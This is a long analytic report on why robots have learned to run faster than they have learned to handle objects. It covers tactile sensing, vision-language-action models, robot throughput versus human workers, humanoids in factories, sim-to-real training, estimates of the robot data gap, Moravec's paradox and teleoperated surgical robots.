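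Figure AI and Tesla are relying on the opposite view. Figure argues that because a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does, it can learn directly from everyday video of people. Tesla has switched to training its Optimus humanoid on video from cameras worn by workers, according to a press report that Brooks quotes. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the remaining gap in robotics a "few-years-away problem", Scientific American reports.

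This view is plausible because a camera can often show that an object has slipped or a cloth has bunched up, and many household jobs tolerate errors of a centimetre or more. The 75% success rate with the SharpaWave hand is also evidence against the strongest form of Brooks's argument, because the controller used no touch sensing. But it did use motion capture, which household robots won't have, to measure the object's position even when the fingers hid it from view.

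In *On the Importance of Tactile Sensing for Imitation Learning*, Funk, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much touch helps in a robot version of Brooks's example. A two-jawed gripper, already holding a match, had to strike it against a strip of striker paper. After 20 demonstrations, a policy that used both a camera and a touch sensor lit the match in 80% of 30 tries. A policy with only the camera succeeded 20% of the time, and one with only touch about 30%. The camera-only policy mostly failed by missing the paper or pressing too lightly or too hard, while the touch-only policy mostly failed by touching the wrong place.

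With 70 demonstrations, the camera-only policy largely made up for its lack of touch under familiar conditions and came close to what the combined policy had achieved with 20. But it remained well behind when the team changed the matches or the striker paper. Seventy demonstrations is tiny compared with what Figure and Tesla plan to collect, so the experiment can't rule out that much larger and more varied datasets would close the gap.

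In the same experiment, training a policy with touch data doubled its success rate from 20% to 40%, even though it ran with only the camera. Touch recordings might therefore improve robots that have no touch sensors, which would help with the problem of fragile fingertips.

There is also evidence that robots can learn from human hands instead of teleoperated robots. In *TouchBridge* (2026), policies trained on human demonstrations succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the same number of teleoperated demonstrations, and the human demonstrations were much faster to collect. However, the method used touch data to convert the human movements into robot ones, so it doesn't show that video alone would be enough. Figure also seems not to be relying on video alone. The month after Brooks published his essay, it announced the Figure 03, which has touch sensors in its fingertips.

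## How quickly and reliably do robots do manual work?

Robots that handle objects without human guidance typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. The best robots fold towels or sort parcels for hours and succeed in 95 to 99% of attempts. They fail much more often on long jobs and with unfamiliar objects. Few companies publish enough figures to compare a working robot with a person doing the same job.

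### How a vision-language-action model works

Most robots that do varied manual work now run on models that learned from large amounts of general data before learning any particular task. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent vision-language-action model from the Californian company Physical Intelligence. It combines a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, with a smaller network that produces movements. The robot then works in a loop:

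1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply images from the present and the last few seconds. The robot also supplies the positions of its joints.
2. A prompt names the task, such as "clean the kitchen", and the next step, such as "open the fridge door". Another model usually chooses the step, though a person can do it. An image generator can add pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later.
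3. The movement network starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into 50 movement commands. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so this is one second of movement.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a new sequence based on newer images.

The robot gets a new sequence every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. If it relied on these updates alone, it could drop a slipping cup before it responded, whereas a person tightens their grip in under a tenth of a second.

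Starting from random numbers lets the model produce one of several good movements. If half the demonstrators reached around the left of a bottle and half around the right, a model that averaged their movements would knock the bottle over.

The demonstrations come mostly from people teleoperating robots. Training adjusts the network until it can predict the person's next commands from the images at each moment. Physical Intelligence also trained π0.7 on failures and clumsy attempts, which would normally make a model worse. It labeled each attempt with its duration, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes and a duration that only the fastest 15% of training attempts achieved. In the company's tests, a version trained without the labels did worse.

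### Learning from practice

A robot that only copies people has trouble recovering from small errors. An error can put it in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next movement is more likely to be wrong too. Practice gives it data on the errors it actually makes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence did this with an earlier model:

1. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
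2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished. A failed attempt counts as a very long one.
3. Each movement gets a positive label if it brought the robot closer to finishing than the second network expected, by some margin, and a negative one otherwise. The expert's corrections always count as positive.
4. The policy trains on all the movements and their labels. The robot then runs with the label set to positive.

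Practice more than doubled the number of tasks robots completed successfully per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved their failures. After practice, they succeeded more than 90% of the time at making a double espresso, folding a T-shirt or pair of shorts, and assembling a cardboard box, but less often at folding button-up shirts. The time limits were generous, at 200 seconds for the espresso or the T-shirt and 600 seconds for the box.

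The practice took a lot of human work. Each round of box assembly used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with an expert standing by, and people also labeled the results and reset the objects. In a stricter test, the robot folded one orange T-shirt correctly 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts, but the shirt always started flat in the same position. All these figures come from the company's own tests.

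### Combining speed and reliability

Hourly throughput depends on both speed and reliability. If p is the success rate, t the seconds per attempt and r the seconds needed to recover from a failure, then:

throughput = 3600p / (t + (1 − p)r)

Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time, takes 20 seconds per attempt and needs 60 seconds to recover from a failure. Each attempt then takes 23 seconds on average, including recovery, and the robot produces about 149 good items an hour. A worker who succeeds 99.5% of the time, takes 8 seconds per attempt and needs 10 seconds to recover from a failure produces about 445 an hour, or about three times as many.

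| Case | Success rate | Seconds per attempt | Seconds to recover | Good items per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 95% | 20 | 60 | 149 |
| Twice as fast | 95% | 10 | 60 | 263 |
| More reliable | 99% | 20 | 60 | 173 |
| Robot with slow recovery | 95% | 20 | 600 | 68 |
| Slow recovery, twice as fast | 95% | 10 | 600 | 86 |
| Slow recovery, more reliable | 99% | 20 | 600 | 137 |
| Worker | 99.5% | 8 | 10 | 445 |

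When recovery takes a minute, doubling the robot's speed helps much more than making it more reliable. When recovery takes ten minutes, perhaps because someone has to walk over from another part of the building, reliability matters more.

The formula leaves out the time people spend clearing failures. The first robot in the table fails about eight times an hour, so a person who clears each failure in a minute spends about eight minutes an hour on it. One person could in principle look after seven such robots, which together would produce about 1,040 items an hour, but some failures would overlap and robots would have to wait for help.

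### Errors add up over a long job

If any failed step ruins the job, a robot that succeeds at 99% of steps completes a 50-step job only about 61% of the time (0.99 to the fiftieth power). To finish 95% of such jobs, it would need to succeed at 99.9% of steps.

Robots are much more reliable when they can notice a failure and try again. If the robot gets a second try at every step, and the second try is also 99% reliable, it finishes the job 99.5% of the time. But a second try often fails for the same reason as the first, and some errors, such as dropping an egg, can't be undone. Rivière and Denain consider cooking especially hard because food that burns while the robot fumbles can't be saved.

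Short laboratory tasks are a poor guide to how well robots do whole jobs. Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. It did much better than its developer's earlier models, which is good evidence that it can work in new places. But cleaning up after a meal takes far more than six steps. According to Rivière and Denain, no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen without help by February 2026.

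### A blind test

Robot makers usually test their own models and seldom run many trials. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on such models and found that they typically reported 10 to 20 trials per condition, without confidence intervals. Measuring a success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 trials.

Arkhangelskiy, who works at Positronic Robotics, ran a more careful test of four publicly available models from other developers. A robot arm with a two-jawed gripper moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. All four models had trained on the same 13 hours of demonstrations. A program chose the next model at random, and the operator didn't know which one was running.

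The two best models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, averaged about 77 seconds per item over 165 runs each. A person teleoperating the same arm averaged 10.5 seconds. These averages count each lost item as 240 seconds, but both models finished about half of their items within 30 seconds. The operator had to make a safety stop in 4.2% of each model's runs.

Comparing the models with teleoperation tests the policy well because both use the same arm and gripper, but it makes the robot look better than a comparison with an ordinary worker would. Arkhangelskiy puts the human pace, presumably by hand, at about 2.7 seconds an item. That is four times as fast as teleoperation and nearly 30 times as fast as the best models.

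The tests also used objects the models had trained on. Even so, moving the camera and a bin to the other side changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 percentage points. However, Arkhangelskiy used each model's default training settings, and π0.5 is older than π0.7, so a newer and better-tuned model might do considerably better.

*LM-X* (2026) compares three models on seven tasks with real robots, including inserting batteries and folding cloth, with 20 trials per task. All three had task-specific training. The developers' own model succeeded 73.5% of the time, a newer version of GR00T 50.7% and π0.5 36.4%. Arkhangelskiy could not distinguish π0.5's performance from GR00T's, so π0.5's poor result in *LM-X* may reflect the different robots and tasks, or the difficulty of getting the best performance from a competitor's model.

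### Results by task

Most of the results below come from companies or research teams testing their own robots, as collected by Rivière and Denain. The blind test is the main exception.

| Task | Success rate | Time compared with a person | New place or objects? | Source of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving four kinds of object between bins | About half within 30 s | 7 times as long as teleoperation | No | Arkhangelskiy, blind test |
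| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | About 5 times as long for simple items | Yes, in a separate demonstration | Physical Intelligence |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | 1.7 times as long | Not in this run | DYNA Robotics |
| Sorting parcels for an hour | 95% | About 4 times as long | No | Figure AI |
| Unloading boxes from containers | Over 99% | Apparently less time | Working warehouses | Interviews with roboticists |
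| Plugging in four kinds of rigid connector | 100% | 27 s each, no human time given | Not stated | Research paper |
| Threading shoelaces | 83% | About 5 times as long | No | ByteDance |
| Precise household tasks, such as using a key | About 52% | About 5 times as long for the key | No | Physical Intelligence |

#### Laundry

Folding has improved most where the items are all alike. DYNA Robotics says its robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% passed a quality check. Its napkin figures are less impressive than they look. The robot folded a little over 850 napkins in 24 hours, about one every 100 seconds. If that is 60% of human speed, a person would need about a minute per napkin, which seems slow unless the fold was elaborate.

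Clothes take robots longer. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded with about 75% of harder items such as jeans, but took at least ten times as long as a person. Folding an inside-out T-shirt took about 20 times as long. But in an unfamiliar home, one of the company's models folded 50 items it had not trained on, and π0.7 could fold T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which it had no laundry training. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 matched expert operators on their first attempts at teleoperating those arms. This is evidence of transfer between robots, though a first attempt at teleoperation is an easy standard to match.

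General-purpose AI models have much more trouble with cloth. In *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), a benchmark with 500 simulated test tasks, the leading models succeeded at 77% of handovers between two arms, 74% of screwing and twisting tasks and 68% of pick-and-place tasks, but only 36% of cloth tasks. When asked to fold a towel in half, GPT-6.2 Astra folded it diagonally and Claude Opus 5.5 crumpled it. The leading models beat the middle group by only 3 percentage points on cloth, compared with 35 to 38 points on assembly, tool use and pick-and-place.

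The laundry results show that robots with enough training can fold cloth well, which suggests that the benchmark paper goes too far in calling cloth a ceiling for all current models. Simulated cloth may also behave differently from real cloth.

#### Warehouse work

Warehouse picking is the manual task in which autonomous robots are closest to replacing people. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks varied goods from storage and stows them at close to human speed per item. It calls a person to help with items it can't handle, and it works in an area that people don't enter. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which isn't a humanoid either, apparently unloads heavy boxes from containers faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the container.

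Robots controlled by vision-language-action models have started to pack orders too. On Physical Intelligence's website, a partner company says that its robots pack real orders every day in customers' warehouses, and that people step in when the model fails. How useful the robots are depends on how often that happens, since a robot that needs help with one order in ten is much less useful than one that needs it with one in a thousand.

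Robots seem to have quickly become faster at sorting parcels. Rivière and Denain judged that Figure AI's robot took about four times as long as an average worker in its one-hour demonstration. In May 2026 its successor almost tied with an intern, Aimé Gérard, in a sorting contest. The robots may have improved that much, but Gérard was new to the job, and the two demonstrations may have required different handling. In a longer run that month, Figure's robots sorted 249,560 parcels in 200 hours, according to the Bulgarian site Money.bg. That is an average of 1,248 an hour over more than a week, about 2% below their pace in the contest.

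#### Assembly and household chores

Robots can do some of the individual movements of assembly, but they don't yet combine them to finish a whole job. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 model has plugged power, USB and network cables into easily reached ports on the front of a computer. By early 2026, nobody had tried to have a robot connect all the cables inside a computer case. Rivière and Denain judge that robots are far from assembling a model of IKEA furniture they weren't trained on. In the closest demonstration in their review, a robot at Berkeley positioned the planks of a simple shelf while a person did all the screwing.

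Household robots can also be slow and unreliable. Figure AI's robot can load a dishwasher, add detergent and start it, but it is about 40% slower than a human and can't load small cutlery. Physical Intelligence's robots have made beds and put clothes in laundry baskets in homes that were not in their training data, though they often needed more than one try. Rivière and Denain point out that speed matters less at home than in a factory, because a robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner the work.

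Public contests could provide more independent evidence. At the August 2026 Games in Beijing, robots had 30 minutes to plug in three vehicles, charge them and return the connectors, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026). In another event, many robots arranged nameplates, printed documents and shredded paper on their own. The city's account gives no success rates or human times, so these events mainly show which tasks robots attempted.

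### Humanoids in factories

A Figure 02 robot loaded sheet-metal parts for 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It loaded 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours, or just under 72 an hour, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. The robot did only this task, in an area prepared for it, while the people around it moved between jobs and dealt with exceptions. Carmakers rarely publish human times for the same work, so the result is better evidence of endurance than of speed.

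About a dozen Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics load and move parts at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a wheel-bearing manufacturer in China. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* gives their success rate as above 98% and their loading time as 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker and 10 for a fast fixed arm. The humanoids therefore load parts at about 40% of the worker's speed.

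The robots' actual output seems to be lower than their cycle time and reliability imply. They handled more than 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours, or around 60 an hour. At 37.5 seconds per cycle and 98% reliability, they should handle about 90 an hour, even if every failure causes a one-minute delay. Each failure would have to cause a delay of almost 18 minutes to bring the rate down to 60, so the robots probably spent much of the time waiting for parts or for other machines. If the 1,000 hours is the total for a dozen robots over a year, each one worked for only about 83 hours, or two 40-hour weeks.

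The robots couldn't hold the parts steadily at first and needed some 15,000 practice grasps to reach even this level. Oil stains, changing light and people walking past also forced the engineers to keep collecting new data in the factory. They now want to cut the loading time to 15 seconds.

UBTech, a large humanoid maker in Shenzhen, gives a similar figure for its Walker S2. Michael Tam, its chief brand officer, told the Financial Times that the robot achieves 30 to 50% of a worker's productivity, Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. The figure applies only to certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control, according to Infostart's *Csalódást okoztak a humanoid robotok, de tömegével gyártják őket* (2026). A person also has to change the robot's hand between tasks. UBTech has little reason to understate its own product, so the figure is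 more believable than most.

The battery maker CATL says its humanoids insert connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed, Rivière and Denain report. The job is hard for a robot because the connectors are on flexible cables that twist and sag. If an outside group confirmed the claim, it would be the best result for a humanoid in a factory so far.

A robot that works at 40% of a person's speed for 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift. This helps a factory that runs one shift, but a factory that already runs day and night would need two or three such robots to replace the staff at each workstation. UBTech aims for its industrial humanoids to reach 80% of human productivity by 2027. It delivered 500 of them in 2025 and planned to make 10,000 in 2026, though Marco Wang, an analyst at Interact Analysis, says many of the uses on show are still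 trials.

In October 2026 the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT proposed Worken, a measure of useful work, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. Worken is the number of active robots multiplied by their autonomous working hours and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task. Ten robots that each work 16 hours at 40% of the benchmark would score 64. If the benchmark were a trained worker's output, the robots would have done 64 hours of a worker's labour, minus the time people spent helping them.

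## Why has running improved faster than handling objects?

Robots learn to run in simulation, where thousands of copies can practise at once, and what they learn usually works on the real machine. Handling objects is harder to learn this way because simulated contact is less accurate, success is harder to score and the objects vary. Better motors and lighter legs also helped robots sprint faster, but these advances improve robot hands less.

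### How a robot learns to run

Engineers train running policies by reinforcement learning, which works as follows:

1. A simulator runs thousands of copies of the robot and gives each one a speed and direction to follow.
2. Many times a second, the policy reads the joint angles, tilt and speed of each copy and sets a target position for every joint.
3. The simulator calculates the resulting movement and scores it. A copy gains points for matching the requested speed and staying upright, and loses points for leaning or jerky commands. A fall ends the attempt.
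4. The training program adjusts the policy so that movements that led to higher scores become more likely, and the copies try again.
5. Engineers load the finished policy onto a physical robot. This last step is called sim-to-real transfer.

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained the four-legged robot ANYmal by running about 4,000 simulated copies of it at once on one graphics processor. It learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and on slopes, stairs and rubble-like obstacles in 20 minutes. Earlier training for rough ground had taken up to 120 hours. Copies that crossed their patch of ground moved on to a harder one, and the steps ranged from 5 centimetres high on the easiest stairs to 20 centimetres on the hardest.

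Those 20 minutes contain about 35 days of walking practice, if each copy takes 25 control steps of 0.02 seconds between updates. With 4,000 copies and 1,500 updates, that adds up to 150 million steps. A physical robot would need much longer, because people would have to pick it up and repair it after falls. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), this is why *sim-to-real* training is now almost universal for two-legged robots.

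No simulation matches the real robot exactly, so engineers vary the physics during training. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot a different floor friction, with coefficients from 0.5 to 1.25, added noise to its sensors and shoved it every 10 seconds. A policy that keeps the robot upright under all these conditions will probably work on the real robot, as long as the real conditions are within the range used in training.

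The method now works just as quickly for humanoids. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking policies for two commercial models, the Unitree G1 and Booster T1, on one gaming graphics card. They varied the robot's mass and the delay before its motors respond. Their reward function had fewer than ten terms, while earlier ones often had more than 20.

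Short training times matter because policies trained in simulation often fail at first on the real robot. Engineers test the policy there, find and correct the simulation's errors, and train again. At 15 minutes a round, they can do this many times a day. Rudin and colleagues note that OpenAI's policy for solving a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, by contrast, took several months to train.

Simulation still leaves out things that matter for sprinting. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) that simulators rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under heavy load. The motors then produce less torque than they did in simulation, which matters most when the robot is running at its limit.

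### Why objects are harder to simulate

A running robot mostly touches just the floor, and only with its feet. *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why simulation has worked better for walking than for picking things up. A hand touches an object in several places at once, and the forces depend on the exact shape and surface of both.

To run fast enough, most simulators treat objects as rigid and use simplified shapes and friction. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, lists soft materials, varying friction and simultaneous contacts among the things simulators model inaccurately. *DexArena* (2026) reports that small errors in shape, friction or motor response affect multi-finger contact even after its developers adjusted the simulator to match real robots. Cloth is even harder to simulate because it can bend almost anywhere, according to *Real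 Garment Benchmark (RGBench)* (2025).

Varying the physics during training helps less with handling objects than with walking. A 200-gram cup weighs about 2 newtons. To hold it, two fingers must each press with 2 newtons if the friction coefficient is 0.5, or 3.3 newtons if the coefficient is 0.3. A policy trained across that range learns to squeeze hard enough for the slippery cup, and may crush a thin paper one. A walking robot can take slightly cautious steps on every floor with little loss of performance.

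Handling objects is also harder to score. A running robot can get a useful score at every step, because its speed and tilt are always known. In a task such as folding a shirt, many movements produce no measurable progress until the end. Rayyan and colleagues rewarded their robot only for completing the task, and compared groups of eight attempts from the same starting position. The robot learns nothing from a group if all eight attempts fail, which happens about 92% of the time at a 1% success rate. The team therefore first trained the robot's policy to copy a scripted controller.

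Even a clear score can be wrong. Gao and colleagues give the example of a part that reaches the right depth in a simulated socket, and so counts as inserted, but would not hold in a real one. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can also learn to exploit errors in the simulator.

Handling objects has also improved more slowly because the objects and goals vary so much. Flat floors are much alike, but a mug, a sock and a bag of rice need different grips, and "put it away" means something different for each. Rayyan and colleagues used more than 150,000 simulated scenes to train a humanoid to walk up to an object and pick it up, and most household jobs only begin with that step.

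### How much success is lost outside simulation

In *DexSim2Real*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested the same policies in simulation and on a physical arm with a four-fingered hand. They ran 50 physical trials of each task for each of three training runs, and the two people judging success did not know which method they were watching. "Plain" in the table means that engineers manually set the ranges over which the simulated physics varied.

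| Task | Plain, simulated | Plain, real | Improved, simulated | Improved, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 93.2% | 71.5% | 96.8% | 92.3% |
| Stacking blocks | 88.5% | 58.3% | 93.1% | 85.7% |
| Inserting a peg | 79.4% | 45.2% | 87.5% | 78.4% |
| Turning a cube in the hand | 65.3% | 32.1% | 81.4% | 71.2% |
| Using a spatula | 57.8% | 28.4% | 77.2% | 67.8% |
| Pouring | 58.1% | 35.7% | 82.1% | 73.5% |
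| Average | 73.7% | 45.2% | 86.4% | 78.2% |

With plain variation, the robot's success rate fell by an average of 28.5 percentage points when it moved from the simulator to the real world, compared with about 8 points for the improved method. The improved method used a vision-language model to compare simulated pictures with real ones and adjust the simulation. It also trained the robot on easier versions of each task first. Without touch sensing, real-world success fell to 70.1%.

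The developers ran these tests themselves, and they had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. Some of the standards were also loose. A pour counted as successful if 70% of the material reached the second container, which most people would consider a poor result for a human.

Performance doesn't always drop when a skill moves from simulation to a physical robot. In *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026), a flexible, tendon-driven arm succeeded in 73% of simulated attempts at each of two tasks, grasping and operating a switch. The physical arm succeeded in 16 of 21 grasping attempts and 18 of 23 switch attempts, slightly better than in simulation, though with so few attempts the difference means little. The team credits its model of how the arm bends. A soft arm may also tolerate small contact errors better because it can give way.

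### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

If simulation is unreliable, robots need training data from another source. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train large language models. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings.

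His figure is easy to reproduce approximately. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute, which gives:

- 300 × 1.3 = 390 tokens a minute
- 390 × 525,960 minutes = about 205 million tokens a year, reading day and night
- 20 trillion tokens ÷ 205 million = about 98,000 years

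A large model could plausibly be trained on 20 trillion tokens, although Dwarkesh's *The sample efficiency black hole* gives a range from tens to hundreds of trillions. Reading 100 trillion tokens would take nearly 490,000 years.

Goldberg concludes that, at current rates, collecting as much data for a general-purpose robot as ChatGPT has would take 100,000 years. Teleoperation can't close the gap quickly because eight hours of work produces only eight hours of data, he told UC Berkeley News in an interview that The Robot Report published as *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). He expects it to take far less time than that, and uses the figure to argue for faster ways of collecting data.

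The comparison is weak because reading time is a poor guide to how much data a robot needs. A model doesn't learn the same amount from an hour of text as from an hour of robot recordings, and nobody knows whether a useful robot needs as many hours of data as a chatbot. The amount of robot data has also grown. *The sample efficiency black hole* refers to millions of hours of demonstrations across the field, and each million hours is about 114 years. By that count, the field has hundreds of years of data, but still no robot that can do complex, open-ended work.

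### Ways to get more data

*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a reply to Goldberg in the robotics newsletter It Can Think, argues that the problem is manageable. It aims for 2 trillion tokens and assumes that a robot produces ten useful tokens a second, so one robot working nonstop would need about 6,300 years. The article raises this to 70,000 years because no robot would run nonstop and collect useful data every second. It then divides by 1,000 robots, by 10 for simulation and by 10 for human video, which leaves 0.7 years.

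The newsletter estimates that the project would cost around a billion dollars. Its answer depends heavily on the last two divisions, because 1,000 robots would need 70 years if simulation and video don't help. Multiplying the two savings also assumes that each source provides information the other doesn't, and the newsletter concedes that both might fail to capture what happens when a gripper touches an object.

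#### Simulation

The best recent results suggest that simulation can teach robots some handling skills. In *VIRAL* (2025), a Unitree G1 trained entirely in simulation walked between tables, setting down and picking up objects, for up to 54 cycles. The FetchMan robot reached and grasped its target in 73.3% of attempts in places it had not seen. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 69 of 100 tests with changed positions, objects or surroundings, while one trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded in 23.

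The result in *Zero-HLM* shows that easily produced simulated demonstrations can make up for their flaws through number and variety. It doesn't show that a simulated demonstration is worth more than a real one, because the policy trained in simulation had eight times as many. But Rayyan and colleagues found that adding more simulated demonstrations for their policy to copy eventually stopped improving it, and only further trial and error raised its performance. Most of these tasks also involve simple grasps, which are easier to simulate than turning an object within the hand.

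#### Human video

Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, and much of it shows people using their hands. He doubts that it will help robots much soon, because it is very difficult to recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture. Brooks argues that video also leaves out touch.

First-person recordings avoid part of the problem. *λ0* (2026) used them and demonstrations by teleoperated robots to train a humanoid on four tasks that combined walking and handling. The humanoid succeeded in 62.5% of 40 attempts, compared with 40% for the best rival policy. *Kinematic-Tactile Aligned Dexterous Retargeting with Contact Wrench Space Alignment* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also recorded forces, using a glove with 19 touch channels. After a person's recorded movements and forces were adapted to a robot hand, the hand poured from a paper cup successfully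 in 96.7% of 60 attempts. The robot was replaying one recorded action, so this is stronger evidence that recording touch helps than that robots can learn to pour in general.

#### Robots at work

Goldberg prefers data from robots that are already doing commercial work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels, and used the data to develop a machine that stacks parcels. The company uses conventional engineering, such as explicit motion planning, to get its robots working, and adds learning where it helps.

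That is far more than one year of data, but it all comes from handling parcels. At 5.5 years of data per calendar year, collecting 100,000 years of data would still take about 18,000 years. A much larger fleet would help only if its robots did varied work, but the data is meant to make robots capable of that.

#### Learning from less

Better learning methods could make much of this data collection unnecessary. *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and sees only about 200 million tokens by adulthood, and notes that people can learn to teleoperate an unfamiliar robot within hours. Goldberg said in 2025 that no robot could change a light bulb. In 2026, Li and colleagues' autonomous hand did so in about half its attempts, using far less than 100,000 years of data, though that success rate is still too low for household use.

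### Moravec's paradox

People may need so little practice because evolution has already prepared them, as the roboticist Hans Moravec argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He attributed this to a billion years of experience encoded in the parts of the brain that control sensing and movement. Abstract thought, he argued, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because people are still new to it.

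"Moravec's paradox" now usually means that tasks hard for people are easy for computers and the reverse. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* distinguishes this broad version from the narrower claim that older skills are harder to reproduce. Neither fits the recent progress of robots very well. Moravec listed mobility among the hard skills, yet it has improved faster than handling. Animals also walked for hundreds of millions of years before people used tools, so if older skills were always harder to reproduce, walking should have been harder than tool use. This comparison is imperfect because two-legged running is much newer than walking and grasping is older than tool use, but the age of a skill is still at best a rough guide to how hard it is to reproduce.

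The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology) that nobody has tested the paradox. He says many tasks are easy for both people and AI, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs, but researchers find these uninteresting and leave them out. The tasks they discuss are mostly easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox appears to hold. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, defends a weaker claim, that how hard a task is for people is at best weakly related to how hard it is for AI.

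Narayanan's objection about which tasks researchers choose to study applies to robots too. Factory arms have moved identical parts between fixed positions for decades, but few people think of this when they say robots are bad with objects. Handling looks uniformly hard partly because researchers have moved on from the easy cases. Still, selection can't explain the whole difference between running and handling, because a floor is easier to simulate than a shirt.

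### The easier problem

Several roboticists questioned how much progress the Beijing races showed. According to The Next Web, Yanran Ding of the University of Michigan said people have "a cognitive bias" that makes them think outrunning a human over a half-marathon is harder than folding laundry. Alan Fern would count it as real progress if a robot could cope with a place it had never seen. Brooks called an earlier Beijing race a "publicity stunt".

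Robots set their sprint records on a flat track with a known route, so their teams could prepare for almost exactly what would happen. The robots didn't have to open doors or carry anything. But the policies that Seo and colleagues trained also handle rough ground and unexpected shoves, without anyone programming each step in advance. Nothing comparable exists yet for robot hands, where a policy that works well on one object can fail on a new one.

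### What would show handling catching up?

Steady improvement on a fixed test with objects the robots had never handled would be more convincing evidence of progress than a faster time on one rehearsed task, which would prove little. Running Arkhangelskiy's blind test every year, with new items each time, would give handling a benchmark something like the 100 metres in running.

Longer jobs need to be tested separately. *DexArena* divides ten jobs into 30 stages and reports that policies that did well on single stages did not reliably finish the whole job. If success on whole jobs began to rise along with success on single stages, robots would be getting better at recovering from their own small errors.

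The best measure of progress in handling may be how much training a robot needs to handle a new object. A humanoid can now learn to walk in 15 minutes of simulation. If an outside laboratory could train a robot to use an unfamiliar tool reliably in about the same time, with similar success in simulation and reality, handling would have gained much of what made running improve so fast.

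## What does surgery show?

Surgical robots make a surgeon's movements steadier and more precise but rarely shorten the whole operation. Nearly all are teleoperated, so the skill is the surgeon's. Autonomous robots have stitched, clipped and cut soft tissue, both in live animals and in organs removed from the body. Some worked more evenly than surgeons, though usually more slowly. The main experiments each covered only two to eight animals or organs.

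### How a teleoperated robot helps a surgeon

In keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, the surgeon works through narrow tubes, called ports, in the wall of the abdomen. Each instrument pivots at its port, so its tip moves in the opposite direction to the surgeon's hand. If 10 centimetres of the shaft are outside the body and 20 are inside, the tip also moves twice as far as the hand, which doubles any tremor.

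A surgeon controls a teleoperated robot from a console, watching a three-dimensional picture from inside the body and moving two handles. The robot's arms copy the movements, and a computer corrects for the pivot. The most widely used system is da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. Its instruments have wrists and seven degrees of freedom, and its software suppresses tremor but makes no decisions about the operation, according to Avram, Lazăr and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. The computer can also scale movements down, so that at a ratio of 5 to 1, moving the hand 10 millimetres moves the instrument's tip 2 millimetres.

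Surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025 (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). Hand-held instruments are still common. Between 2012 and 2019, surgeons used them in about three-quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations on patients admitted to US hospitals.

### Time and quality compared with surgery by hand

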